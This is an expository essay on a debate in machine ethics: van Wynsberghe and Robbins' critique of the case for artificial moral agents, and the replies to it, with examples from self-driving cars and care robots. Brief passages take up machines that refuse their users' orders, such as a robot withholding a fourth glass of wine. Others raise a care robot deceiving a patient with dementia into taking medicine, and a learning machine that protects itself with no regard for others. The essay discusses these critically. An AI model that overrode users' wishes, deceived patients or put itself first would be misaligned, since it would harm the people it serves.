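# Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' critique of the reasons for building artificial moral agents

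## What is an artificial moral agent, and what was the dispute about?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave or reason ethically. Its central object is the artificial moral agent (AMA), roughly a machine that works out for itself what it morally ought to do. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, then at the Technical University of Delft, examined the arguments machine ethicists give for building such machines and rejected all of them. They concluded that machine ethicists still owe the public a good reason for building AMAs, and that companies should not sell robots with supposed ethical reasoning skills in the meantime. The paper appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, online on 19 February 2018 and in print in 2019. Four replies had appeared by the autumn of 2021.

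### Origins of the field

Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" before the research began, in a 1987 *AI Magazine* article called "A Question of Responsibility". He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and assumptions whether or not their programmers intend it, and suggested that we may need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" (quoted in Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*). A research community formed around the idea at a 2005 symposium held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson edited a volume that came out of that meeting, *Machine Ethics*, published in 2011.

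Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009) brought the subject to more readers. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) credit Wallach and Allen with coining the term "artificial moral agent", though Allen had already used it in the title of a 2000 paper with two other colleagues.

Most work on the ethics of AI is about how developers should design, test and deploy their systems. Machine ethics, a smaller branch, is about how the machines themselves should behave. In their article *Machine Ethics* (2007), Anderson and Anderson began their case for the field by observing that what machines do already has ethical consequences. Susan Leigh Anderson has described the field's ultimate goal as creating autonomous ethical machines.

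### The definition

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define artificial moral agents as "robots capable of engaging in autonomous moral reasoning". They mean that the robot reasons about a situation "without the direct real time input from a human user" and aims at "going beyond safety and security decisions about a context".

The word "robots" is narrower than their own usage, since their examples include software with no body, such as a program that listens in on emergency calls. Because the definition requires "moral reasoning", a machine could do the right thing for years and still not qualify if nothing in it reasons about right and wrong. The clause about real-time input excludes a robot under remote control but allows one whose programmers fixed its principles long ago. The last clause matters most to the later dispute because it excludes machines whose only merit is that they are harmless,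 such as a lift door with a sensor that stops it closing on people. The definition does not require consciousness, feelings or responsibility.

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, divide the definition into a positive element, a negative element and a limiting condition. They call it circular because it defines autonomous moral reasoning as moral reasoning about a situation. This criticism is half right, since the definition explains "autonomous" as having no human at the controls but explains "moral" only as something more than safe.

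Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, quote the definition but work with a fuller one, which draws on criteria that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. Under this fuller definition, an AMA takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgements on its own, and acts on those judgements in complex and novel situations. Formosa and Ryan use the word "bots" to cover both software and robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't require an AMA to act, and this added requirement fits some of the field's prominent examples poorly. MedEthEx, a program by the Andersons that Formosa and Ryan count among the early potential AMAs, advises doctors on ethical dilemmas but leaves any action to the doctors.

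### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006 and restated the scheme in 2009 in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention this older vocabulary but set it aside, although several of their respondents rely on it.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose operation has ethical consequences. Formosa and Ryan's example is a kettle that can burn your hand. An implicit ethical agent acts safely or rightly because its designers built it to, without representing any ethical principle. For example, a cash machine pays out the correct sum, as an honest teller would, but nothing in its program represents honesty.

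An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose what to do. Moor compares it to a chess program, which represents the board and the legal moves and uses them to calculate a good move. The Andersons' program EthEl works similarly when a patient refuses medication. It weighs the harm that a missed dose might do against respect for the patient's autonomy, and experts' judgements guide the weighing. A full ethical agent, such as an ordinary human adult, is an explicit agent that also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something, as beliefs are) and free will. A machine of this kind would be an artificial person, and nobody has built one.

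Moor allowed that one machine may belong to more than one kind, and Formosa and Ryan conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes unclear. They also divided explicit agents into machines that can handle moral questions in a single domain and machines that could handle them in any domain. The bar for the single-domain kind is low. Their example is a self-driving car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because it is programmed with the rule that maximising total happiness is right. They thought engineers could already build a crude version of this car, and left open whether anyone should.

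Sison and Redín deny that such a car, or any explicit agent, deserves the word "ethical". They argue that it follows an algorithm, and that whether the algorithm expresses an ethical rule or a mechanical one is accidental to what the machine does. It selects means but never its own ends, and it works in one domain, whereas moral agency covers the whole of life. If they are right, researchers have misnamed these machines, but one can still ask whether there is good reason to install a program like EthEl on a ward.

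The more serious difficulty is that the parties use "AMA" for different kinds of machine. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term for explicit and full agents, and read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as saying that people should build only implicit ones. Poulsen and colleagues extend it to implicit agents. One of them, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, objects that van Wynsberghe and Robbins treat AMAs as if they had to be moral agents in the way that humans are. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' definition points to explicit agents, since it requires only reasoning. But some of their worries fit full agents better, such as that people will think a morally reasoning machine deserves rights, or even citizenship, which Saudi Arabia had granted to a robot named Sophia in 2017. Some of the disagreement in the replies comes from this inconsistent use of "AMA".

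### Earlier critics

Others had objected to AMAs before. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2008 that people own robots and are responsible for them, so robots should remain in human service and their makers should avoid turning them into moral agents. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued the same year that designers should keep responsibility "tethered to humans". Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that the project is moot because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Amanda Sharkey, writing in 2017, thought machine ethicists misappropriate the word "ethical" and asked for "safe" machines instead.

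Two of the replies qualify van Wynsberghe and Robbins' summary of these critics. Fossa doubts that Johnson, Bryson and Tonkens oppose every sort of AMA. He thinks they object to machines as fully responsible agents, which leaves room for tools that are sensitive to moral considerations while people remain responsible. Formosa and Ryan report that Tonkens makes a wider case, which includes the argument that creating a moral agent and then keeping it as a slave would itself be wrong.

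The earlier critics all argue against AMAs, saying that they would blur responsibility, lack an agreed ethics to run on, or rely on a misleading name. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins instead examine the arguments in favour. They place the questions of how to build an AMA, and whether anyone can, outside the scope of their paper, so a working prototype would not by itself answer them. Formosa and Ryan overlook this when they list "we cannot build them" first among the objections they draw from the paper. They cite a remark about Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins read as showing how hard it is to define ethics in computational form.

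The paper gives several reasons for raising the issue in 2018. Machine ethics was attracting a good deal of press coverage, as well as money from Elon Musk and others. Robot sales were also growing. The International Federation of Robotics counted 41,060 professional service robots sold in 2015, up about a quarter from 32,939 in 2014. These figures show that more robots were entering hospitals and armies, but not that any of them reasoned morally.

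### The reasons under attack

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins collect the following reasons from the literature:

- Inevitability: Wallach and Allen held that robots with moral decision-making abilities will become a technological necessity.
- Preventing harm: Matthias Scheutz argued that only morally competent robots can keep harm to people to a minimum.
- Complexity: Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit expected increasingly autonomous systems to need "ethical subroutines", because engineers cannot foresee every situation.
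- Public trust: Vincent Wiegel thought that AMAs would raise our confidence in machines that act on our behalf.
- Preventing immoral use: a robot that can judge its orders could refuse to take part in wrongdoing.
- Better moral judgement: James Gips and Eric Dietrich suggested that machines could behave better than people do.
- Better understanding of morality: Gips, Moor and Wiegel expected the attempt to build AMAs to teach us about ethics.

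The entry on immoral use has no name beside it because Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite no machine ethicist who relies on that reason. They introduce it through the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired burglar enlists his robot as an accomplice. The lack of a citation is a weak spot in the paper, which sets out to test the reasons machine ethicists actually offer.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins announce six reasons for building artificial moral agents but discuss seven under separate headings. Their abstract omits complexity, and their conclusion omits the prevention of harm. Formosa and Ryan count and answer seven, while Sison and Redín write of six but list seven in a table. The number doesn't affect the argument, and the confusion is understandable because the reasons overlap.

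Van Wynsberghe and Robbins write that the reasons for building artificial moral agents (AMAs) are "often intertwined", and that the case for AMAs sounds convincing more because the reasons depend on one another than because any of them is strong. In their example, the argument is that robots are inevitable and could harm us, so we should make them into AMAs. The argument from complexity adds that a designer who cannot predict what a robot will encounter cannot write the safe response in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose testing each reason separately.

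That test is fair to a reason offered as sufficient by itself, but less fair to a premise in a larger argument. A machine ethicist can grant that neither the possibility of harm nor unpredictability calls for moral reasoning on its own, and still maintain that the two together do when no human can step in. To defeat this combined argument, a critic has to show that one of its premises is false, not just that each is insufficient alone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do sometimes dispute the premises, notably when they deny that unpredictable machines have to work in unrestricted surroundings.

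### The replies

Poulsen and colleagues responded first, in March 2019. In their paper, eight machine ethicists and commentators address the reasons one by one, under their own names, and agree that research into AMAs is worthwhile. Chomanski's 2020 commentary, published in the same journal as the critique, challenges the moratorium and makes a presumptive case for allowing the sale of AMAs. Formosa and Ryan, whose article appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2021, defend AMAs for some purposes and contexts and reject blanket verdicts for or against them. Sison and Redín followed in September 2021, with a print version in 2023. They agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that nobody needs AMAs, but base this conclusion on an Aristotelian account in which only living beings capable of voluntary action can be moral agents.

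The 2019 reply defends AMAs on conflicting grounds. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher, expects AMAs to become inevitable once machines can learn about any domain of fact, while Adam Poulsen rejects inevitability as a reason and wants AMAs mainly because there are too few care workers. Rosas and the Andersons believe that machines could behave more morally than humans. The philosopher Erica Neely expects them to be no better or worse than humans, and she calls the prevention of misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building them.

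Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built simple ethical robots, concedes the most. He agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, denies that complexity gives a special justification for them, doubts that they would increase public trust, and is not persuaded that even full ethical agents would reason better than humans. His interest is scientific, and he builds computational models of moral behaviour to find out what it requires. He also thought the call to halt commercial development was premature, because in 2019 the only explicit ethical agents he knew of were a few laboratory prototypes.

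## Do machines in morally serious situations need moral reasoning, or only safe design?

Three of the reasons for building AMAs concern machines that work among people: that moral machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, and that complex machines need moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer each by saying that careful design is enough. Their respondents repeatedly use the example of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time and whose passengers have no time to take the wheel. The car will hit several people unless it swerves, in which case it will hit one.

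### Inevitability

The argument from inevitability, pieced together from remarks by Wallach, Allen, Scheutz and others, runs as follows:

1. Robots will inevitably work in morally salient contexts, which are settings such as hospitals and battlefields where what happens matters morally.
2. A robot that works in such a context needs moral reasoning.
3. So robots with moral reasoning are inevitable.

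Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will keep entering hospitals and armies, but they deny that a robot needs moral reasoning merely because it works there. Their first argument is a reductio ad absurdum of Scheutz's claim that any everyday situation can become morally charged if whatever the machine does, or fails to do, might hurt someone. By that standard, they reply, factory robots would have to be artificial moral agents, since some have killed people. They also widen "harm" to cover stolen personal data, which can lose people a mortgage or expose them to blackmail. An internet-connected fridge or kettle can do this kind of harm, so it too would need moral reasoning, which they call "simply untenable".

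The kettle is a poor example because Scheutz was writing about an artificial agent that faces a choice between actions, and a kettle has no choices to make. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but point out that some machines may need moral reasoning even if most do not. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics and contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, doubts that it is even absurd to say household devices need moral reasoning, because they could share a single moral reasoner on their network.

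Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a stronger argument when they distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role, which means making the moral decision. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, but its trainers make it safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a program called Corti analyzes the caller's breathing and speech during emergency calls to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack. It passes the estimate to the operator, who decides what to do.

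Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use Corti to pose a dilemma for machine ethicists. If machine ethicists mean that robots in hospitals and armies will inevitably receive moral roles, Corti suggests otherwise, since it does valuable work in matters of life and death without one, and there is no reason to think that it must take over the operator's role. If they mean only that robots will be present in such places without moral roles, the claim is true but already familiar, since hospitals contain microwaves and coffee machines.

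In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa argues that if a task calls for moral agency when people do it, a machine that takes over the whole task autonomously necessarily takes on a moral role. Corti doesn't contradict this, because it automates only part of the operators' job. It would take on a moral role if it replaced them and sent out the ambulances itself. Designers could make a machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but it would then stop being autonomous and lose much of its appeal. Driving calls for moral agency, and a self-driving car that needed human help in an emergency would defeat its own purpose. Fossa sees three options: ban such cars, build them with no moral sensitivity, or build them to respect moral constraints, which he prefers.

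In the same reply, Rosas argues instead that Corti needs an operator because it is not yet reliable enough about the facts. If it could recognise heart attacks as dependably as a cash machine counts money, it could send the ambulance without any ethical reasoning, since its designers could build in the few rules it needed. Fossa's conditional therefore shows that somebody has to deal with the moral side of an automated task, but not that the machine has to do so by reasoning.

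Sison and Redín object that people still choose whether to automate. Legislators can ban a machine or require a human in the loop, and the existence of landmines obliges no government to lay them. They also thought in 2021 that commercial pressure was easing, since Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in self-driving cars and one projection put the transformation 30 years away. That reading of the market has not held up well. By July 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had cars without drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body.)

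The logical point still holds, because people decided to put those cars on the road. Fossa had granted that a human decision always comes first, but thought it naive to expect people to make it on purely moral grounds. There is therefore little support for the claim that AMAs are inevitable in the strict sense. Formosa and Ryan add that even if the prediction were true, it would not count in favour of AMAs, and would at most be a reason to stop opposing them.

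### Preventing harm, and the word "moral"

According to the argument from harm, engineers should build morally competent machines because machines can hurt people and only morally competent ones can keep that harm to a minimum. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that minimizing harm requires moral competence. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, and ovens have lights to show that the hob is hot. Where a safety feature is not enough, people restrict where they use the machine, as they do when they keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. They say machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the solution to a safety problem.

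Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to calling these machines "moral". They argue that machine ethicists who only want machines that do no harm should call them "safe robots", and that those who want something more have to explain what makes a machine moral beyond being safe. They borrow the roboticist Noel Sharkey's description of "moral" as a linguistic "trojan horse", a word that brings in a web of human concepts that play no part in how a computer works. They fear that people will come to believe a "moral" robot cares about them, and that manufacturers will profit from the mistake.

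Fossa finds this confused, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins insist that ethics is more than safety and so cannot consistently tell everyone to say "safe" instead of "moral". He imagines a patient a century from now with a failing body but clear judgement. She decides to stop eating, but her robot carer keeps feeding her, without hurting her. The robot is safe, yet many people would say that it wrongs her. Fossa would gladly give up the word "agent", which encourages people to think of machines as human, but he sees no substitute for "moral" here.

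Erica Neely argues that calling a machine "moral" does not imply that it has feelings, since utilitarian, Kantian and virtue ethics do not depend on a capacity to feel. That is a good answer to philosophers, but Sharkey worries about how everyone else will understand the word. An old man living with a care robot, for example, may not be thinking of ethical theory. The Andersons share some of this concern and think it wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. The charge that the word misleads people seems to count more against careless marketing than against the research.

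Formosa and Ryan give the main reply on harm itself. They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough: when doing nothing will let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value such as autonomy. They add the condition that leaving the judgement to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

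Failure to rescue is the least convincing of these. Formosa and Ryan say that a safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not pull anyone out either. Sison and Redín answer that engineers can build a separate rescue robot. This seems right, because designers can specify the two things a robot lifeguard has to do, which are to notice a drowning swimmer and fetch him. Moral reasoning becomes relevant only if two people are drowning and the robot can reach just one.

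Conflicts between people are harder to prevent by design. In an experiment by Alan Winfield, a simulated robot guard tried to stop others from falling into a hole but could not save them all. Keith Miller and two colleagues commented that the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical. Formosa and Ryan accept that better machines will face fewer such choices, but not that they will face none. A car may still face the crash described above however good its brakes are, and a robot triage nurse may have more patients than it has medicine for, so someone has to decide whose safety comes first.

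Sison and Redín answer that machines face these conflicts only if people let them. The law could require a human decision, much as it forbids selling guns to minors, and a human can take responsibility for the result, which a machine cannot. Such a rule works for triage, where a nurse is usually available, but it works badly for cars, because a passenger cannot take over in half a second. Byford also cites research suggesting that passengers are unlikely to stay alert during the ride. Strictly requiring a human decision would therefore come close to banning self-driving cars.

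Safety and autonomy can conflict when a patient refuses medicine, because a robot built only for safety might insist that she take it. A designer could deal with Fossa's patient by writing a rule in advance, for instance that the robot must stop when a competent patient says no. Such a rule would work less well where the danger grows with every missed dose and the robot has to judge how much danger is too much. The Andersons designed EthEl, their medication program, to make that kind of judgment, and it is the best example in the debate of a use for ethical reasoning inside a machine. But a medication robot can often telephone a nurse. When it can, Formosa and Ryan's case for leaving the nurse out rests on the claim that asking her would be too inefficient, which is a weak reason to hand a moral decision to a machine.

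Adam Poulsen thinks designers can have both safety and ethics if they put safety first. In his example, a powered wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, which respects her independence, but locks her out when she is about to hit something. The example shows that the two aims are compatible, but the wheelchair may not need to reason, since an engineer could program the handover as an ordinary rule.

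### Complexity and restricted surroundings

The argument from complexity tries to show why ordinary rules will run out:

1. Robots are becoming so complex that engineers cannot predict what they will do in new situations.
2. Robots will work in unstructured human surroundings, where unpredicted behaviour can hurt people.
3. Engineers cannot write a safe response in advance for a situation they have not foreseen.
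4. So robots need moral competence to govern their own behaviour.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can restrict a machine's surroundings. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, may have no idea which move it will make next, but this troubles nobody because all it can do is place a stone on a board. They also consider the objection that humans hold moral roles despite being unpredictable, and answer that society restricts dangerous humans by imprisoning them. Neely points out that society imprisons people who have broken its rules, not everyone who might. She sees a double standard in trusting strangers by default but distrusting machines.

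Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turned the remark about AlphaGo into a general proposal. He took the term "envelopment" from robotics, by way of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A dishwasher works well because its makers put the whole task inside a box. A humanoid robot washing up in a kitchen would share the room with people and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate and scrub it. Robbins holds that people should use an AI system only if they know enough to put suitable limits around it. They need to know its training data, possible inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries, but not how it reaches its decisions.

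Corti passes this test. If it raises a false alarm, an ambulance may be sent unnecessarily. If it misses a heart attack, the caller is no worse off than without Corti, assuming operators still listen as carefully as they would without it. A triage robot fails the test because patients could present an endless variety of situations and a misjudgement could kill.

Self-driving cars also fail, because their inputs are whatever happens on the road and their outputs can be fatal. AlphaGo, by contrast, would still only produce moves in Go even if it took in video from every security camera in the world. To envelop a self-driving car, planners would have to build separate roads with signs that transmit signals, and keep out cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers. Robbins admits that such an envelope might be unethical, since people would have to arrange their lives around the machines. He concludes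 that it would be wrong to use a machine if its envelope is too difficult to build, as he thinks it is for driverless cars.

Formosa and Ryan answer that if this caution limits self-driving cars to special zones, everyone outside the zones will still be exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous. The zones would not be free of dilemmas either, since one car may break down in front of another or an animal may get through the fence. Sison and Redín reply that AMAs bring ethical problems of their own. This is true, but it does not establish which set of problems is worse.

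When Formosa and Ryan wrote, claims about the safety of self-driving cars were largely forecasts. IIHS has since found that Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS president David Harkey said the result holds "on a limited scale". It is still a serious problem for Robbins, whose principle would have kept these cars off ordinary streets. It does much less to support the case for moral machines, because nothing suggests that moral reasoning explains the cars' record.

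The Andersons, two of the machine ethicists, defend the argument while disputing its third premise. They say that a general ethical principle, which their programs learn from particular cases, can guide a machine through situations nobody anticipated, and they report having seen this in their own projects. If so, a designer can prepare for the unforeseen, but only by giving the machine a principle to apply.

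Rosas focuses on how much of the world a machine can know about. He thinks AlphaGo shows that unpredictability is the wrong issue. A machine that could learn facts in any domain and move about freely would learn what harms itself and others. If its makers kept moral rules from it, it might protect itself with no regard for anyone else. They could try to prevent it from acting at all, but Rosas suspects that this would be impractical and perhaps more dangerous than letting it learn morality.

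Robbins rules such machines out because no one can draw an envelope around a machine that is meant to do everything. In 2019 he compared debating their ethics to debating whether it is right to eat unicorn meat. That comparison is weaker now that companies sell language models that can be used for work in almost any field. However, Rosas's argument does not apply to the car, which needs information about roads and the people on them but not about the world at large.

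### Is a car with a crash rule an ethical agent?

Engineers could settle the unavoidable crash in advance by writing a rule for it. Formosa and Ryan count their happiness-maximising car as an explicit ethical agent, but Rosas thinks cars in general should most likely be implicit agents, reasoning only about the facts, and that the law should constrain what they do in such dilemmas.

The answer depends on what is in the program. Imagine two cars that steer identically in this crash. The first compares two head counts and turns towards the smaller number, but only its engineers have the reason for doing so in mind. The second assigns a value to each outcome and applies a general principle, so it can also handle a combination of cyclist, wall and bus that nobody had listed. Only the second represents anything ethical. A rule fixed beforehand does not make a car an explicit agent, and Formosa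 and Ryan's car is one only if its software contains the reason for its rule.

This weakens Formosa and Ryan's central argument about cars. They say that the car must make the moral decision itself because there is no time to consult a human. The lack of time does prevent a human from deciding during the crash, but engineers and legislators can decide months earlier. To show that the car needs moral reasoning, Formosa and Ryan also have to show that nobody can foresee the cases well enough to write adequate rules, so their case for moral cars depends on the argument from complexity.

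Carmakers deny that they are programming moral dilemmas. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, they have generally rejected the utilitarian solution and say that they program cars to be safe. One approach, responsibility-sensitive safety, sets rules for keeping a certain distance that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. But when a collision is unavoidable, what the car does will still affect who gets hit, even if the company wrote no rule for crashes.

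Waymo's disclosures are consistent with this. Waymo (2022) described tests that put its software into emergencies caused by other road users, such as a vehicle running a red light, and compared the software's ability to avoid a crash with a human's. Semafor's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (December 2025) describes AI components that predict what other road users will do and reach decisions the company calls "demonstrably safe". Waymo ranks interests in at least one case. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), a Waymo representative said that with large animals the priority is "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans. That is a value judgement, but people appear to have made it beforehand. No good public evidence shows that any driverless car in service reasons from ethical principles,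 though companies reveal too little about their software to rule it out.

A recent accident also casts doubt on the example itself. On 23 January 2026, during school drop-off, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car within two blocks of a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered a minor injury. Waymo said that its car braked and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison begins only when the child comes into view, whereas a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing a crossing guard, other children and a row of double-parked cars. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough.

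If Koopman is right, the important decision in many "unavoidable" crashes is how fast the car approaches, and it is made well before the crash. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could fairly call this a matter of safe design, since engineers can tell a car to slow down near schools. But the engineers also have to decide how much to delay passengers for a given reduction in the risk to children, a judgment they can't make from sensor data alone.

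## Would moral machines earn trust, prevent misuse, judge better than people or teach us about morality?

Safe design may make moral reasoning unnecessary in most machines, but machine ethicists also expect AMAs to bring benefits that ordinary machines lack.

### Trust

Like Wiegel, the Andersons hoped that moral machines would reassure the public. They presented machine ethics as a more realistic answer to fears about AI than halting its development. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that public acceptance does not make a technology acceptable. People accept phones that track their location, for instance, but the tracking may still be wrong.

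Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also question whether anyone can trust a machine. Following the philosophers Annette Baier and Judith Simon, they say that people feel betrayed when someone they trust lets them down, but only disappointed when something they rely on fails. People don't usually think objects have intentions, so they rely on objects rather than trust them.

A machine ethicist who still appeals to trust has to say what the public should trust. If it is the algorithm, its makers have to open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the development process, someone has to set standards and certify products, as Fairtrade does. These measures considerably weaken the argument from trust, because engineers and regulators could adopt all of them for machines with no moral reasoning.

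Formosa and Ryan answer that trust has two dimensions, predictability and understanding. People trust a car to start because it is predictable, but trust a friend to help because they understand that she cares about them. Moral reasoning may make a machine easier to understand but harder to predict. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it is faulty, whereas a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child.

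Formosa and Ryan add that people already blame robots, and so can feel let down by them. But this does not show that feeling let down by a machine makes sense, and elsewhere they warn against blaming robots for what their developers or owners did. They also concede that moral reasoning could make a machine less trustworthy, for example if a care robot deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust does not count for or against AMAs in general.

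Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of inconsistency for arguing both that robots need moral competence because they are unpredictable and that the public will trust robots that have it. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Rosas calls this a misunderstanding, since he thinks moral rules would make an unpredictable machine less dangerous. He is right that the two claims are compatible. I may have no idea what a friend will say next and still be confident that she won't steal from me. Whether engineers can make a machine dependable in this way is a separate, practical question.

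The machine ethicists disagree about what would produce trust. The Andersons rely on transparency, since their machines act on an explicit principle that people can trace to cases on which ethicists agree. Neely thinks perfect consistency is unnecessary, because people trust one another based on how they usually behave. Winfield suggests that an old person might trust a care robot if it could answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" and then behaved as she expected. He doubts that its ethical behaviour would be the reason for that trust, and points out that nobody will know without field trials.

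In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) came close to running such a trial. Sixty-two US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war and chose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 49% of the cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answers. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again.

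The robot had this influence even though some cadets said they did not trust it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the study does not test Wiegel's claim, because it compared a robot with a human, not a robot that reasons morally with one that does not. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference between the robot and human advisers.

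Another experiment bears on the Andersons' premise that transparency matters for trust. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. When ChatGPT's advice came with an argument, 70% approved of pushing if the advice favoured it and 27% if the advice opposed it. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different from those with one. Advice credited to "a moral advisor" had about the same effect as advice credited to ChatGPT.

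Participants who followed the advice found it more plausible when it included reasons, but reasons did not make people more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues think people welcome any advice that relieves them of a dilemma. If so, transparency may help people check a machine, but many will follow it without checking. That would support van Wynsberghe and Robbins' worry about blind trust in algorithms.

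People may also be less comfortable with a machine that makes moral decisions than with one that applies existing rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants considered an AI in one role or the other. Their average preference for AI was 46.9 when its task was moral compliance and 34.5 when it was moral decision-making. This is evidence against the idea that giving machines moral judgement will reassure the public, although the study measured stated preference rather than trust built up through use. Trust in an AI's moral verdicts also depends on people's prior beliefs and general attitude to AI, according to Liu and Moore's *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, so such trust is a poor guide to whether a machine deserves it.

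### Misuse

One argument for building moral machines is that they might refuse bad orders. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such machines would restrict people's freedom, and that it is often unclear which orders are bad. In one of their examples, a couple are drinking at home when an argument turns violent. The woman tries to escape in her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and prevents the engine from starting. In another, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it may harm the person's health, but refusing overrides their wishes.

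Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral reasoning does no better, because it will not start for a drunk driver under any circumstances. This is true, but moral reasoning alone would not help the woman either. The car would also need information about the violence, and if her word were enough, any drunk driver could tell the same story. An emergency override that alerts the police might help her more. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen says he would not make a breathalyser an AMA, because its central purpose is to keep people safe and either choice in such a dilemma could do harm.

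The respondents disagree about the wine. Formosa and Ryan say a relative should usually fetch it, out of respect for the person's autonomy. Poulsen wants care robots to put wellbeing above pleasure. The Andersons would have the robot take the doctor's instructions into account, so it might refuse and contact the doctor if the patient drank more than a set amount.

Neely argues that whether the robot should bring the wine depends on its purpose. If it is there to extend its owner's reach, like a grabber for high shelves, it should bring the wine. If the patient has agreed to have it look after her health, it should probably refuse. She adds that patients may withdraw from treatment, and that in palliative care a patient's comfort may matter more than her health. She therefore thinks a care robot could benefit from moral reasoning, while a robot that only fetches things may not need it.

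Even people who work on the problem disagree about what a good robot would do, which partly supports van Wynsberghe and Robbins. But designers cannot avoid the question by leaving moral reasoning out. If they build a robot that always fetches the wine, they have decided that the owner's wishes come first. Neely's approach lets them settle many such cases in advance, so preventing misuse is a weak general reason for building AMAs. Winfield also warns that people could subvert ethical robots and use them for harm.

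### Better judgement

Gips remarked in 1994 that few humans live as moral saints, but that a robot could. He and others hoped that machines would be impartial, consistent and tireless. The roboticist Ronald Arkin similarly argues that military robots would follow the laws of war and would not rape or pillage. Moral reasoning has little to do with that last advantage, since a machine without lust or greed has no motive to rape or pillage. Rosas and the Andersons add that evolution has disposed humans to favour themselves and their own groups. Rosas thinks that people usually do wrong because they are tempted, not because they don't know moral norms, and that engineers could build machines without the temptation.

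Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that machines could make better moral judgments than people only by some standard of moral truth. They think this requires moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and that humans can know those truths. If a machine discovered moral truths that no human knew, people would have to take its superiority on faith. A machine's consistency would also not be a benefit if it were consistently wrong.

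Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, show why machines' consistent errors can be worse than people's varied ones. Some human drivers protect themselves at the expense of pedestrians, but others do not, so the risk to pedestrians is partly random. If every self-driving car protected its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, the transport system itself would be biased against pedestrians.

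Formosa and Ryan claim that their defence does not depend on moral realism. They imagine a split-second choice between swerving into a tree, which would kill the person in the car, and driving on, which would kill a child. A human can only act on instinct, but a car could have time to weigh the moral considerations. They argue that the car could act better than the human because it is morally better to weigh these considerations before making a life-and-death decision.

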